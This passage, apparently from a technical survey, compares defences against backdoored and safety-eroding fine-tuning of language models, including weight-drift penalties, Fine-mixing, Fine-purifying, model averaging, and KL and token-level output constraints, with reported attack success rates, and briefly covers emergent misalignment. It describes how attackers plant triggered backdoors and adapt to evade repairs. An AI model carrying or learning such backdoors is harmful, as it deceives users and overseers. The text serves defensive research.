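Nearly all of the gain comes above ρ = 0.1, and raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowers accuracy by less than one point. The trade-off looks very favourable, but sentiment classification is an easy task for a language model and probably requires little drift from the clean model.

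The closest test of staying near the start is a version of Lisa with the penalty but no safety data. Its harmful score rose only from 32.3 to 34.1 when the share of harmful examples rose from 10% to 30%, which is consistent with the argument for limiting drift. Accuracy fell to about 87% and 85% respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same approach gave 4.2% accuracy. A model that never trained on those problems scored 4.3%, so the penalty had prevented the useful learning altogether.

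Huang and colleagues also compared Lisa with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC had a harmful score of 41.8, slightly worse than Lisa's, and an accuracy of 11.58%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a task with two answers, so the model was probably no longer giving usable answers. This suggests that the penalty strength was badly chosen, which makes the comparison weak evidence about EWC itself. But the result shows that a penalty can ruin performance on the task without keeping the model safe.

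### Restoring harmful behaviour at a small distance

Lisa worked less well in a later test. *Safety Anchor* used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, four tasks and 10% harmful data. Averaged over the tasks, Lisa with its recommended settings reduced the harmful score from 70.70 under ordinary fine-tuning to 52.45, so more than half of the answers to malicious requests were still harmful. Average task performance fell from 78.07 to 73.50.

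The same paper also challenges distance limits more directly. The researchers trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its L2 distance from the safe starting weights below 1. At step 60 the harmful score was 8 and the distance was 0.90. By step 600 the harmful score had risen to 73, while the distance had fallen slightly to 0.88. Training had moved the weights to a different point at almost the same distance from the start.

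In the same study, learning an ordinary task moved the weights by more than 2. A defender who allowed that much drift would have set a limit more than twice as loose as the one that failed. That limit seemed to be working at step 60, so a short test can also mislead.

This is strong evidence against treating a small L2 distance as proof of safety, but the experiment had no triggers, so it doesn't show how far a model must move to learn a backdoor. Safety training may leave a model's harmful abilities largely intact and only make it refuse, in which case a small change could be enough to undo the refusals. Connecting an arbitrary trigger to a new behaviour might take a larger change, or a smaller one, since the behaviour only has to change on triggered inputs.

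Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason why weight limits fail. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. To a first approximation, the change in the result before the layer's nonlinear step is

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and input, and ΔW and Δh are the changes in them. Keeping ΔW small controls the second term, but the original weights can still amplify a change in the layer's input. Peng and colleagues conclude that a defence has to constrain both weights and internal activations, and they name Lisa among the methods that constrain only weights.

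The argument is weaker for a limit on the whole network. With the same prompt, a layer's input can change only if the weights of earlier layers have changed, so Δh would be zero if every layer kept its starting weights. The formula does show that small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through the network, which means K can be large.

### Penalising movement in some directions only

If distance alone is a poor guide, a defender can penalise some directions and leave others free. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, take the weights of a language model after safety training and subtract its weights before safety training. They call the result the alignment direction. AsFT allows fine-tuning to move the model along this direction and penalises the rest of the movement:

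L_task(w) + λ · ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

ΔW is the change in the weights during fine-tuning, and C⊥ is a projection that keeps only the part of that change at right angles to the alignment direction. The defender sets λ. The method needs no safety data, but it needs the weights from before safety training, which the makers of many open models publish.

Yang and colleagues chose the direction after measuring how far they could move the weights before a model became unsafe. Llama 2's weights could move 0.1287 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. The gap was even wider for Qwen 2 and Gemma 2.

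In the default test, Llama 2 learned to sort news articles by topic from 1,000 examples, 10% of them openly harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 17.6, and AsFT reduced it to 4.0 with the same task accuracy, 84.3%. With 20% harmful data, AsFT reduced the score from 46.8 to 6.0 and lowered accuracy by one point. Lisa, starting from the same safety-trained model, scored 16.8 and 20.0 in the two tests and lost more accuracy than AsFT.

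Across four tasks, the average harmful score was 35.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 10.8 for Lisa and 6.9 for AsFT, which also had the highest average task performance. The mathematics problems remained the hardest case, with AsFT reducing the harmful score from 56.0 to 14.4 while accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. Yang and colleagues found that any λ from 0.1 to 10 reduced the harmful score without hurting task performance, but accuracy fell when λ was above 10. Such a wide range would make λ much easier to choose without measuring the attack.

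Blocking a few known harmful directions will not help, because harmful directions are everywhere in the weight space. *Safety Anchor* confined training to a randomly chosen, very small part of that space, and the training restored harmful behaviour in every trial. AsFT is also based on direction, but it is less exposed to this problem because it penalises everything except the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues found that random directions were almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.008, so the penalty applies to them nearly in full.

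It is unclear how much AsFT gains from leaving the alignment direction free. Updates from harmful data were almost at right angles to that direction, so a plain L2 penalty would resist them about as strongly as AsFT does. Yang and colleagues show that penalising only movement along the alignment direction does not reduce the harmful score at any λ. This confirms that the harm comes from movement in other directions, but it does not show that AsFT works because it leaves the alignment direction free. Their six baselines do not include a plain L2 penalty around the fixed starting weights. The closest is Lisa, which uses a moving reference and a second dataset.

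The case for AsFT as a backdoor defence rests on inference. A backdoor unrelated to safety training is unlikely to lie along the alignment direction, so the penalty should hinder the model from learning it. But the penalty would hinder useful learning in the same way, and none of these tests used a trigger to measure which it hinders more.

### Freezing single modules

Defenders can also hold part of the network completely still and leave the rest free. In terms of the penalty, this means

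L(w) + Σⱼ (λⱼ/2) · ‖wⱼ − w₀ⱼ‖²

where j numbers the modules of the network, λⱼ is infinite for the frozen modules and zero for the others. There is no penalty strength to tune, only a choice of modules.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, tested this against a triggered backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter language model, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, a three-word trigger phrase was followed later by a highly toxic sentence. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the average probability, according to a classifier, that the model's output after the trigger phrase is toxic.

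Without a defence, ASR was 0.29. Each of the model's 24 layers contains an MLP, a block that processes each word position separately. Freezing a single MLP reduced ASR by more than half, to between 0.12 and 0.14, and freezing two early MLPs and the word embeddings reduced it to 0.10. Fine-tuning had lowered the loss on general text from 3.35 to 3.25, and the models with frozen modules kept all of that improvement.

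The reason freezing worked is less clear. When Lamparth and Reuel disabled modules in a finished backdoored model, only those in the first eight layers mattered much. Yet freezing the MLP in layer 22 during training worked slightly better than freezing the one in layer 2. They suggest that freezing changes which solutions training can find, so the backdoor forms in a different place. If so, defenders do not need to know where a backdoor would normally form, but a longer or stronger attack might work around the frozen part. In a much smaller model with all its MLPs frozen, a weak backdoor still formed after 50% more training.

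The undefended backdoor was also weak, at 0.29, and the model was small by current standards. Lamparth and Reuel say others must check whether the result holds for stronger attacks and larger models. Evidence from openly harmful data is not encouraging. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which freezing the neurons most important to safety did not generally prevent later fine-tuning from undoing it.

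## The case for moving a backdoored model back towards clean weights

A defender who downloads a finished model had no control over its training, but may be able to undo part of its drift. People who publish specialised language models usually start from public pre-trained weights, such as those of Google's text model BERT, and anyone can download the same weights from the official source. If the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, it lies in the difference between those weights and the suspect ones. Moving the suspect weights part of the way back helps if the backdoor stops working before the model loses its skill at the task, or if a little clean data can restore the skill without restoring the backdoor.

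A defender who instead discards the suspect model and fine-tunes the clean weights can end up with a much less accurate model if they have little labelled data. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Fine-mixing* with 64 labelled clean examples. On SST-2, where the model labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, BERT reached 76.10% accuracy, compared with 92.32% when fine-tuned on the full training set. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, it reached 49.95%, no better than guessing. The attacker trained on far more data, so the suspect model has learned useful things that the defender cannot reproduce from 64 examples.

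### Fine-mixing

Three of the researchers behind Fine-mixing also wrote the 2021 attack paper on anchoring, but here the defender decides how strongly to pull the model towards the reference. The method has three steps:

1. **Mixing.** The defender keeps a randomly chosen share ρ of the suspect model's weights and resets the others to their pre-trained values.
2. **Embedding repair.** The defender resets the embeddings of 200 suspicious words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model.
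3. **Fine-tuning.** The defender trains the repaired model on the 64 clean examples for 640 steps.

If w₀ is the pre-trained model and w_B the backdoored one, the first step gives

w_mix = w₀ + m ⊙ (w_B − w₀)

where m contains a 1 for each weight the defender keeps and a 0 for each weight the defender resets, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

The second step is needed because attackers often use rare words as triggers. A small clean dataset hardly ever contains those words, so fine-tuning on it does not change their embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning normally moves a word's embedding by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When poisoned data constantly repeat a rare word, its embedding moves much further than expected from the word's frequency in ordinary text. They therefore divide each embedding's drift by the logarithm of that frequency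 and reset the 200 embeddings with the highest scores. In one backdoored model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. Against an attack that alters only the trigger word's embedding, the repair lowered ASR from 44.63% to 14.25%.

Mixing is a one-step version of the drift penalty. On average it keeps a fraction ρ of the movement in every direction, so it shrinks the task movement and the backdoor movement equally. In the quadratic model, with a learning rate of 0.005 and λ = 1, a penalty would take about 320 steps to reduce the backdoor movement to 20% of its original size. Mixing with ρ = 0.2 does this immediately. Training on clean examples then restores the task movement but not the backdoor movement, because the clean loss is nearly flat in the backdoor direction. Random mixing came from *Mixout* (2019), which used it during ordinary fine-tuning as an alternative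 to an L2 penalty towards the pre-trained weights.

L2 drift understates how much mixing in clean weights reverses a backdoored model's changes. If a defender keeps a random fifth of the backdoored weights and resets the rest to their clean values, the drift is still about 45% of its original length (the square root of one fifth). But its component along the original direction is only a fifth of the original length, and the rest of the remaining drift is at right angles to that direction.

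Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on three sentiment datasets, using rare words or a fixed sentence as the trigger. Before the defence, the attack success rate was 100% in every case.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Fine-mixing | Average ASR after | Highest ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 91.70% | 89.53% | 16.64% | 22.75% |
| IMDB | 93.28% | 91.56% | 17.92% | 66.19% |
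| Amazon | 95.46% | 93.55% | 12.03% | 21.10% |

On SST-2, plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning on the same 64 examples both left ASR at 100%. Fine-pruning sets some weights to zero, rather than to their pre-trained values, before fine-tuning. Some of the ASR that remains after Fine-mixing isn't due to the backdoor, because a two-label classifier that gets a tenth of its inputs wrong will sometimes give the attacker's answer by mistake.

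The 66.19% on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, is a real failure of the defence. There, the attacker used a trigger word and trained the task and the backdoor together, instead of adding the backdoor to a clean fine-tuned model. The defender had to keep 50% of the suspect weights to regain enough accuracy, compared with 10% to 30% on SST-2.

### How much of the suspect model to keep

Zhang and colleagues chose ρ by raising it from zero until accuracy on clean data passed a fixed threshold, such as 89% on SST-2. The defender can do this without knowing the trigger, but needs a clean validation set in addition to the 64 training examples, so the defence uses more than 64 labelled examples in total.

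Keeping more of the suspect model raises accuracy but, beyond some point, restores the backdoor. For one trigger-word attack on SST-2, the method removed the backdoor when ρ was between 0.05 and 0.3, with the best results near 0.2. Within that range, accepting lower accuracy did not reduce the attack success rate, which was 14.19%, 14.86% and 16.22% with accuracy thresholds of 89%, 85% and 80%. Mixing without the final fine-tuning also removed the backdoor at a ρ of about 0.3, but accuracy fell sharply.

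The paper defines ρ in two opposite ways, so anyone comparing results needs to check which definition applies. In the mixing formula and the experiments, ρ is the share kept from the backdoored model. A later passage describes it as the share taken from the pre-trained weights, with a higher ρ removing more of the backdoor.

The trade-off was much worse on harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues accepted a loss of about ten points by lowering the accuracy threshold to 80% for QNLI and for QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Even so, with 64 examples, a trigger sentence still worked on 88.71% of QQP inputs and 86.02% of QNLI inputs. In one difficult case, the attack success rate stayed above 70% at every value of ρ.

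More clean data helped Fine-mixing, but it also reduced the benefit of keeping the suspect model. With 512 clean examples on QQP, Fine-mixing reached 80.33% accuracy and left the attack success rate at 37.75%. Fine-tuning clean BERT on the same examples reached 77.20%, so the defender gained only about three points of accuracy by keeping a model with a working backdoor. Fine-mixing makes most sense when clean data are scarce and the task is easy enough for a few examples to repair the model.

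Attackers could also prepare for the defence. In one test, the attacker heavily penalised changes to the trigger word's embedding during training so that the repair step would not flag it. Fine-mixing then left the attack success rate (ASR) at 21.85% on SST-2 and 32.48% on QNLI. When the attacker used output anchoring with λ set to 0.1, the backdoor gained little extra protection, and ASR fell to 16.22% on SST-2.

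Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tested Fine-mixing on larger language models, again on SST-2, with three kinds of trigger.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after Fine-mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 18.73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 27.49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 9.42% |

Average accuracy changed by little more than a point in any model. The advantage over plain fine-tuning therefore extends well beyond BERT, but two failures don't show in the averages. A phrase trigger still worked 49.20% of the time in Mistral, and a long trigger worked 52.50% of the time in Llama. Lin and colleagues also tested their own method, Locphylax, which plants known backdoors in the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore them. It left average ASR between 2.92% and 5.88% without using the pre-trained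 weights.

### Fine-purifying

Fine-mixing resets useful and harmful changes alike, so a defender would do better to reset only the harmful ones. The size of a change does not reliably show whether it is harmful. In a variant of Fine-mixing, the defender kept the weights that had changed most and reset the others. The average attack success rate on SST-2 was 25.42%, compared with 16.64% when the weights to keep were chosen at random. Against the attacker who protected the trigger's embedding, the variant's attack success rate was 59.46%.

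Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, compare each weight's drift with its curvature. Their method, Fine-purifying, rests on a theory that treats the noise in gradient descent as a random walk. Under that theory, a weight's expected squared drift is proportional to the curvature of the training loss for that weight. The defender cannot see the attacker's training data, but can estimate curvature from a few clean examples, using the same Fisher information as EWC. The score for weight i is

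rᵢ = δᵢ² / Hᵢ

where δᵢ is its drift from the pre-trained value and Hᵢ its curvature on clean data. If only the task moved the weight, the curvature on the attacker's data and on clean data should be similar, so rᵢ stays moderate. If poisoned examples moved it, the attacker's data had extra curvature that clean data do not show, and rᵢ is large.

Unlike EWC, which pulls only weakly on weights with low clean curvature, Fine-purifying resets such a weight if it has moved a long way.

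The method does not use a sharp cut-off. It estimates the probability pᵢ that a weight is clean and keeps that share of its drift:

wᵢ = w₀ᵢ + pᵢδᵢ

To find pᵢ, Zhang and colleagues model the scores of clean and poisoned weights as two gamma distributions with averages k_C and k_P. The odds that a weight is clean are then

ℓᵢ = ρ/(1 − ρ) · √(k_P/k_C) · exp(−(rᵢ/2)(1/k_C − 1/k_P))

and pᵢ = ℓᵢ/(1 + ℓᵢ). Here ρ is the defender's prior guess at the share of weights that are clean. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose k_C is 1, k_P is 100 and ρ is one half. A weight with a score of 1 keeps 86% of its drift, and a weight with a score of 10 keeps 7%. After this step, the defender fine-tunes the model on the clean examples, as in Fine-mixing.

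In the experiments, the defender had eight clean examples per class for fine-tuning. The tests covered four datasets, two models (BERT and its successor RoBERTa) and two kinds of trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.79% to 23.60% with Fine-purifying and 36.48% with Fine-mixing, while accuracy fell from 91.92% to 86.19% and 85.50%, respectively. Fine-purifying had the lower ASR in 13 of the 16 combinations. Its advantage was largest against trigger sentences in BERT, where ASR was 25.78%, compared with 52.07% for Fine-mixing. For a trigger word in BERT on QQP, ASR was still 60.97% after Fine-purifying.

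Zhang and colleagues then changed the score to find which part mattered. Using squared drift alone left ASR at 38.10%, and using curvature alone left it at 63.28%. Neither did better than random mixing, so the benefit comes from the ratio of the two. Shrinking every weight's drift by the same proportion left ASR at 35.89%, almost the same as random mixing, which supports treating mixing as a uniform pull towards the reference.

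A defender may not know which version of a pre-trained model the attacker started from. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original weights with a version adapted to financial or legal text, the attack success rate after Fine-purifying fell from 28.80% to 26.54% for BERT but rose from 18.40% to 26.98% for RoBERTa. They argue that such versions differ from the original mostly in directions unrelated to the task or the attack, but the RoBERTa result suggests that using the wrong version can still weaken the defence. Fine-purifying cannot remove a backdoor that is already in the pre-trained weights.

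### Averaging with other models

Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying need clean data to repair the task after the reset. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, avoid this by averaging the suspect model's weights with those of other models that people have fine-tuned for the same task. All the models must have the same architecture. If model k has weights w₀ + δₖ, the average of n models is

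w₀ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

Averaging the weights of n models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights w₀ preserves the movement they all share and shrinks movement that only one model made to 1/n of its size. Because the models share the task but not the backdoor, averaging reduces the backdoor's movement away from w₀ while keeping most of the task movement. The defender does not need a copy of w₀ to do this.

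Arora and colleagues averaged the weights of six BERT models, one clean and five with different backdoors. They also measured how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, which is roughly the lowest attack success rate (ASR) a defence can reach.

| Dataset | Average ASR before | After averaging | Clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
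| OLID (offensive language) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the remaining attack success rate is ordinary error, except for about 11 percentage points on QNLI. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and on SST-2 the average rose slightly, from 92.4% to 92.9%.

*BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, objects that Fine-mixing and merging both depend on verified clean models and that no theory guarantees complete removal without harm to the task. The second objection is fair, but the first is too strong for averaging, where the models do not have to be clean if their backdoors differ. On SST-2, Arora and colleagues averaged five backdoored models and reduced the attack success rate to between 4.0% and 48.6%, depending on the attack, compared with 3.9% to 47.5% when they included the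 clean model.

Averaging a backdoored model with clean ones works less well when the backdoored model makes up more of the average. With one clean model, the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 remained between 34.7% and 66.1%. Using a clean model trained on IMDB instead of SST-2 left ASR above 99% for two of the five attacks, but adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews reduced those figures to 13.1% and 5.1%. ASR was 67.3% when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean one for three, probably because longer training had produced more drift.

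Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, note that averaging typically needs three to six related models and weakens when several share the same backdoor. They propose swapping whole modules between models instead of averaging every weight. Suppose a two-layer linear network has clean weights W₁ and W₂, and fine-tuning changes them by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. Ignoring a small product of the two changes, the backdoor's effect on the output comes from

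W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

A two-layer network that takes its first layer from one backdoored model and its second from another contains only half of each backdoor. Li and colleagues prove that, on average, the outputs of the two possible swapped networks are at least as far from those of the original backdoored models as the averaged network's outputs are. However, this distance does not guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR), and the proof covers only linear networks with two layers. For deep models, they search for which modules to swap and use 20 to 50 clean examples per class to pick the best result.

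### When the backdoor survives merging

People also merge models trained for different tasks to get one model that does them all. The argument for averaging is weaker here, because the skill for each task comes from a single model, just as the backdoor does. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) merged six image classifiers, all fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Two of the six, both for satellite images, had backdoors. After plain averaging, accuracy on the satellite tasks fell from 91.93% to 79.04%, but the backdoors still worked on 93.08% of triggered images.

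The backdoors also affected tasks whose own models were clean. On photographs of house numbers, the trigger worked on the separate clean model 36.24% of the time and on the merged model 73.15%. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the backdoor lies in weights shared by all the tasks.

Their defence combines merging with a reset to pre-trained weights. For each task, it constructs an artificial disturbance to stand in for the unknown trigger, learns which weights respond to it, and resets the task-specific changes in those weights. This raised accuracy on the two satellite tasks to 89.77%, but the attack success rate was still 64.47%. On one of the tasks the rate was 85.56%, so even a targeted reset left that backdoor largely intact.

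Adding a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks helped more. Plain averaging then left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 29.51%, close to the 24.78% that the triggers achieved on separate clean models. This fits Arora and colleagues' results, in which the most useful models to merge with were those trained for the same task.

### Backdoors as vectors in weight space

Pawlak and colleagues describe these methods in the same terms. They define a backdoor vector as the difference between the weights of a backdoored model and those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. This difference excludes most of the change from learning the task, which drift from the pre-trained weights would include. Defenders who knew the vector could subtract it and keep the useful learning, but computing it requires the clean fine-tuned model they lack.

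Pawlak and colleagues tested whether subtracting one backdoor's vector can defend against a different backdoor. The defender plants a backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, calculates its vector, and subtracts that vector when merging models. This requires no information about the attacker's trigger or target. The method could work if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, and some do. For triggers that exploit weaknesses in the shared base model, backdoor vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72, where 1 means the same direction. For fixed BadNets triggers, the average was only 0.39 to 0.47.

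Subtracting a backdoor vector reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only modestly. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, subtracting the white-square vector reduced the ASR of a trigger that exploits the base model from 84.01% to 66.83%, and subtracting a vector from another simple trigger reduced it to 65.26%. Accuracy fell by less than half a point. Subtraction barely reduced the ASR of a stronger attack that combined several backdoor vectors, from 99.99% to 99.83%. The experiments used only CLIP-like image models, and Pawlak and colleagues caution that their method assumes changes to the weights add up linearly.

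*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tries to estimate the backdoor direction. It treats the drift as the sum of a clean part, which affects only ordinary images, and a triggered part, which affects only images with the trigger. The paper reports that this separation holds for common attacks on large pre-trained image models. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model further to estimate the triggered part, then subtracts it. If the two parts are separate, Fine-mixing loses accuracy because it shrinks both, and a defender who can find the triggered part has no reason to move the rest of the model back towards the pre-trained weights.

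## The case for constraining outputs instead of weights

Weight distance is an unreliable guide to what a model does. In the *Safety Anchor* experiment, a model became harmful while its distance from the safe weights hardly changed. Large weight changes can also have no effect. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) argue for this reason that models with similar weights can behave differently, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. The alternative is to let the weights change and penalise changes in what the model computes for particular inputs.

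### Penalties on outputs and on internal features

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let p₀ be the reference model's probabilities and p those of the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v)/p(v))

where v runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. If the choice is only between refusing and complying, and the reference refuses with probability 0.99 but the new model with probability 0.1, the divergence is about 2.2. Some methods swap the two distributions, which changes the numbers but keeps the purpose. The defender adds λ times the average divergence to the training loss.

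A simple case shows what λ does. Suppose the training data give the answers to some input with probabilities q, and the network can fit each input separately. The penalised loss is then lowest at

p = (q + λp₀)/(1 + λ)

In this simple case, a plain KL penalty with weight λ lets the model move 1/(1 + λ) of the way from the reference to the training data, which is 91% for λ = 0.1 and 50% for λ = 1. That share is the same for a customer's useful answers and an attacker's triggered ones. A penalty on weights resists rare examples more than common ones, because rare examples add little curvature to the loss. A KL penalty averaged over the training data does not, because rare examples also count for little in the penalty. A defender who wants the KL penalty to resist a backdoor more than the task therefore has to choose which tokens or inputs it covers.

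Mukhoti and colleagues penalise changes in internal features instead. Their method, LDIFS (short for L2 distance in feature space), minimises

L(w) + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Here Φ(xᵢ) is the list of numbers that several layers of the network produce for training input xᵢ, Φ₀(xᵢ) is the same list from the reference model, and N is the number of inputs. Preserving only the last layer's features did not work well.

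One study compared LDIFS with L2-SP by fine-tuning CLIP on ten image tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, LDIFS reached 82.21% accuracy and L2-SP 80.78%. After fine-tuning on house numbers, average accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.29 points with LDIFS and 2.11 with L2-SP. LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did but kept the features closer to the original. These experiments measured forgetting and involved no attacks.

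### Holding the first few tokens in place

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues apply the constraint mainly to the start of an answer. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, such as "I cannot". When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens shifted most.

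Their constrained fine-tuning replaces the ordinary loss on each training answer with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ)))

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ is the strength that the defender sets for position t. The gradient for each token equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

2σ(−βₜ · log(p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ)))

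This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference. Once a token is ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 for β = 2, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, so the early tokens soon stop changing while the later ones train almost as usual. The loss has no separate penalty term, but it can be derived from a reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty at each position.

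One test of constraining outputs used a triggered backdoor. The fine-tuning data contained 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that included a trigger and were paired with harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful requests | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after constrained fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | with trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
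| Llama-2-7B-Chat | without trigger | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | with trigger | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | without trigger | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Gemma hardly learned the backdoor. In most cases, the constraint only slightly reduced useful learning from clean data. It lowered Llama's score from 51.7 to 50.1 for summarising conversations and from 99.1 to 98.5 for writing database queries. On school mathematics, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, a loss of about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. Gemma's scores changed by less than a point. However, Qi and colleagues measured these effects in separate runs without poisoned examples, so they did not show a model learning a task and resisting a backdoor at the same time.

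This backdoor also suited the defence. The triggered examples were in the training data, so the constraint acted on them without the defender needing to identify them. The attack had to change the opening of an answer from refusal to compliance, whereas a backdoor that inserts a security flaw halfway through a program would mostly affect later tokens, which the method barely constrains.

### Holding selected tokens in place

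Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, chose which tokens to protect by their identity. They had a safety-trained model answer harmful questions and, at each position, compared the probability it gave every token with the probability from its base model. The 50 tokens with the largest average increase over the base model became the "safety tokens", among them "I", "cannot", "provide" and the comma. Making these tokens more likely in the base model reduced its attack success rate on harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas boosting random tokens had almost no effect.

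Their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty to these 50 tokens only, with more weight on those that safety training changed most. During training, the reference predicts each token from the preceding text in the example. If the example is a harmful answer, its opening makes the reference less likely to refuse, so the reference gives the weakest guidance on the examples where the defender needs it most. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the reference makes without the user's prompt, mainly near the start of the answer.

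The tests used 4,500 task examples and 500 openly harmful examples without triggers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with task accuracy followed by ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. AsFT is the method from Yang and colleagues that penalises movement away from the alignment direction in weight space.

| Method | School mathematics | Film-review sentiment | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
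| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.65% / 94.5% | 95.87% / 95.0% | 89.9% / 95.0% |
| Constrained first tokens | 55.95% / 80.0% | 92.32% / 45.5% | 89.3% / 45.5% |
| AsFT | 80.50% / 48.0% | 95.41% / 93.5% | 89.1% / 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.89% / 29.5% | 92.78% / 20.5% | 89.1% / 13.5% |

PACT had the lowest ASR on every task, though it lost three points of accuracy on sentiment. The constraint on first tokens did much worse than in its original tests. The model's mathematics accuracy before fine-tuning was 56.56%, so the constraint blocked all improvement and still left an ASR of 80%. On Llama 3.1 the same constraint let the model learn the mathematics task but left an ASR of 78.5%, so its performance depends heavily on the model and settings.

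PACT's advantage comes more from correcting the reference than from choosing tokens. On news topics, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left an ASR of 73.0%. Restricting it to the safety tokens reduced this to 69.0%, weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%, and adding the predictions the reference makes without the prompt reduced it to 10.5%. The plain KL penalty did no better than AsFT's weight penalty, which left an ASR of 70.5%. This suggests that constraining outputs is not always better than constraining weights. The safety tokens are also specific to refusals, so they would do little against a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

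### Five defences against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares KL and LDIFS with three other kinds of defence. The paper covers emergent misalignment, where a model misbehaves broadly after narrow training, rather than triggered backdoors. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice about everyday life.

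The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with a separate run for each subject. They then asked the fine-tuned models general questions unrelated to the training data, and another language model judged the answers. They also asked new questions about the training subject. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on legal advice.

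| Defence | General questions | Legal questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2.21% | 8.73% |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 26.75% | 22.03% |
| Persona vector | 1.00% | 3.93% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.46% | 18.07% |
| Random safe data, 5% | 2.33% | 21.20% |
| Selected safe data, 5% | 0.79% | 21.73% |

The persona-vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to shift that way. Inoculation, which has a similar aim, adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompt. The selected safe data are ordinary helpful answers, excluding refusals, to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does.

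The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% on all four subjects. LDIFS had almost no effect on them, and changing its λ from 0.01 to 1 made no clear difference. LDIFS also barely changed what the model learned from harmless tasks, so the penalty was probably too weak to affect training much at any of these strengths. If so, the result is weak evidence about feature penalties in general.

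The choice of λ mattered a great deal for KL. These figures come from a separate sweep, so the values at 0.1 can differ slightly from those above.

| λ | Legal training, general questions | Legal training, legal questions | Medical training, general questions | Medical training, medical questions |
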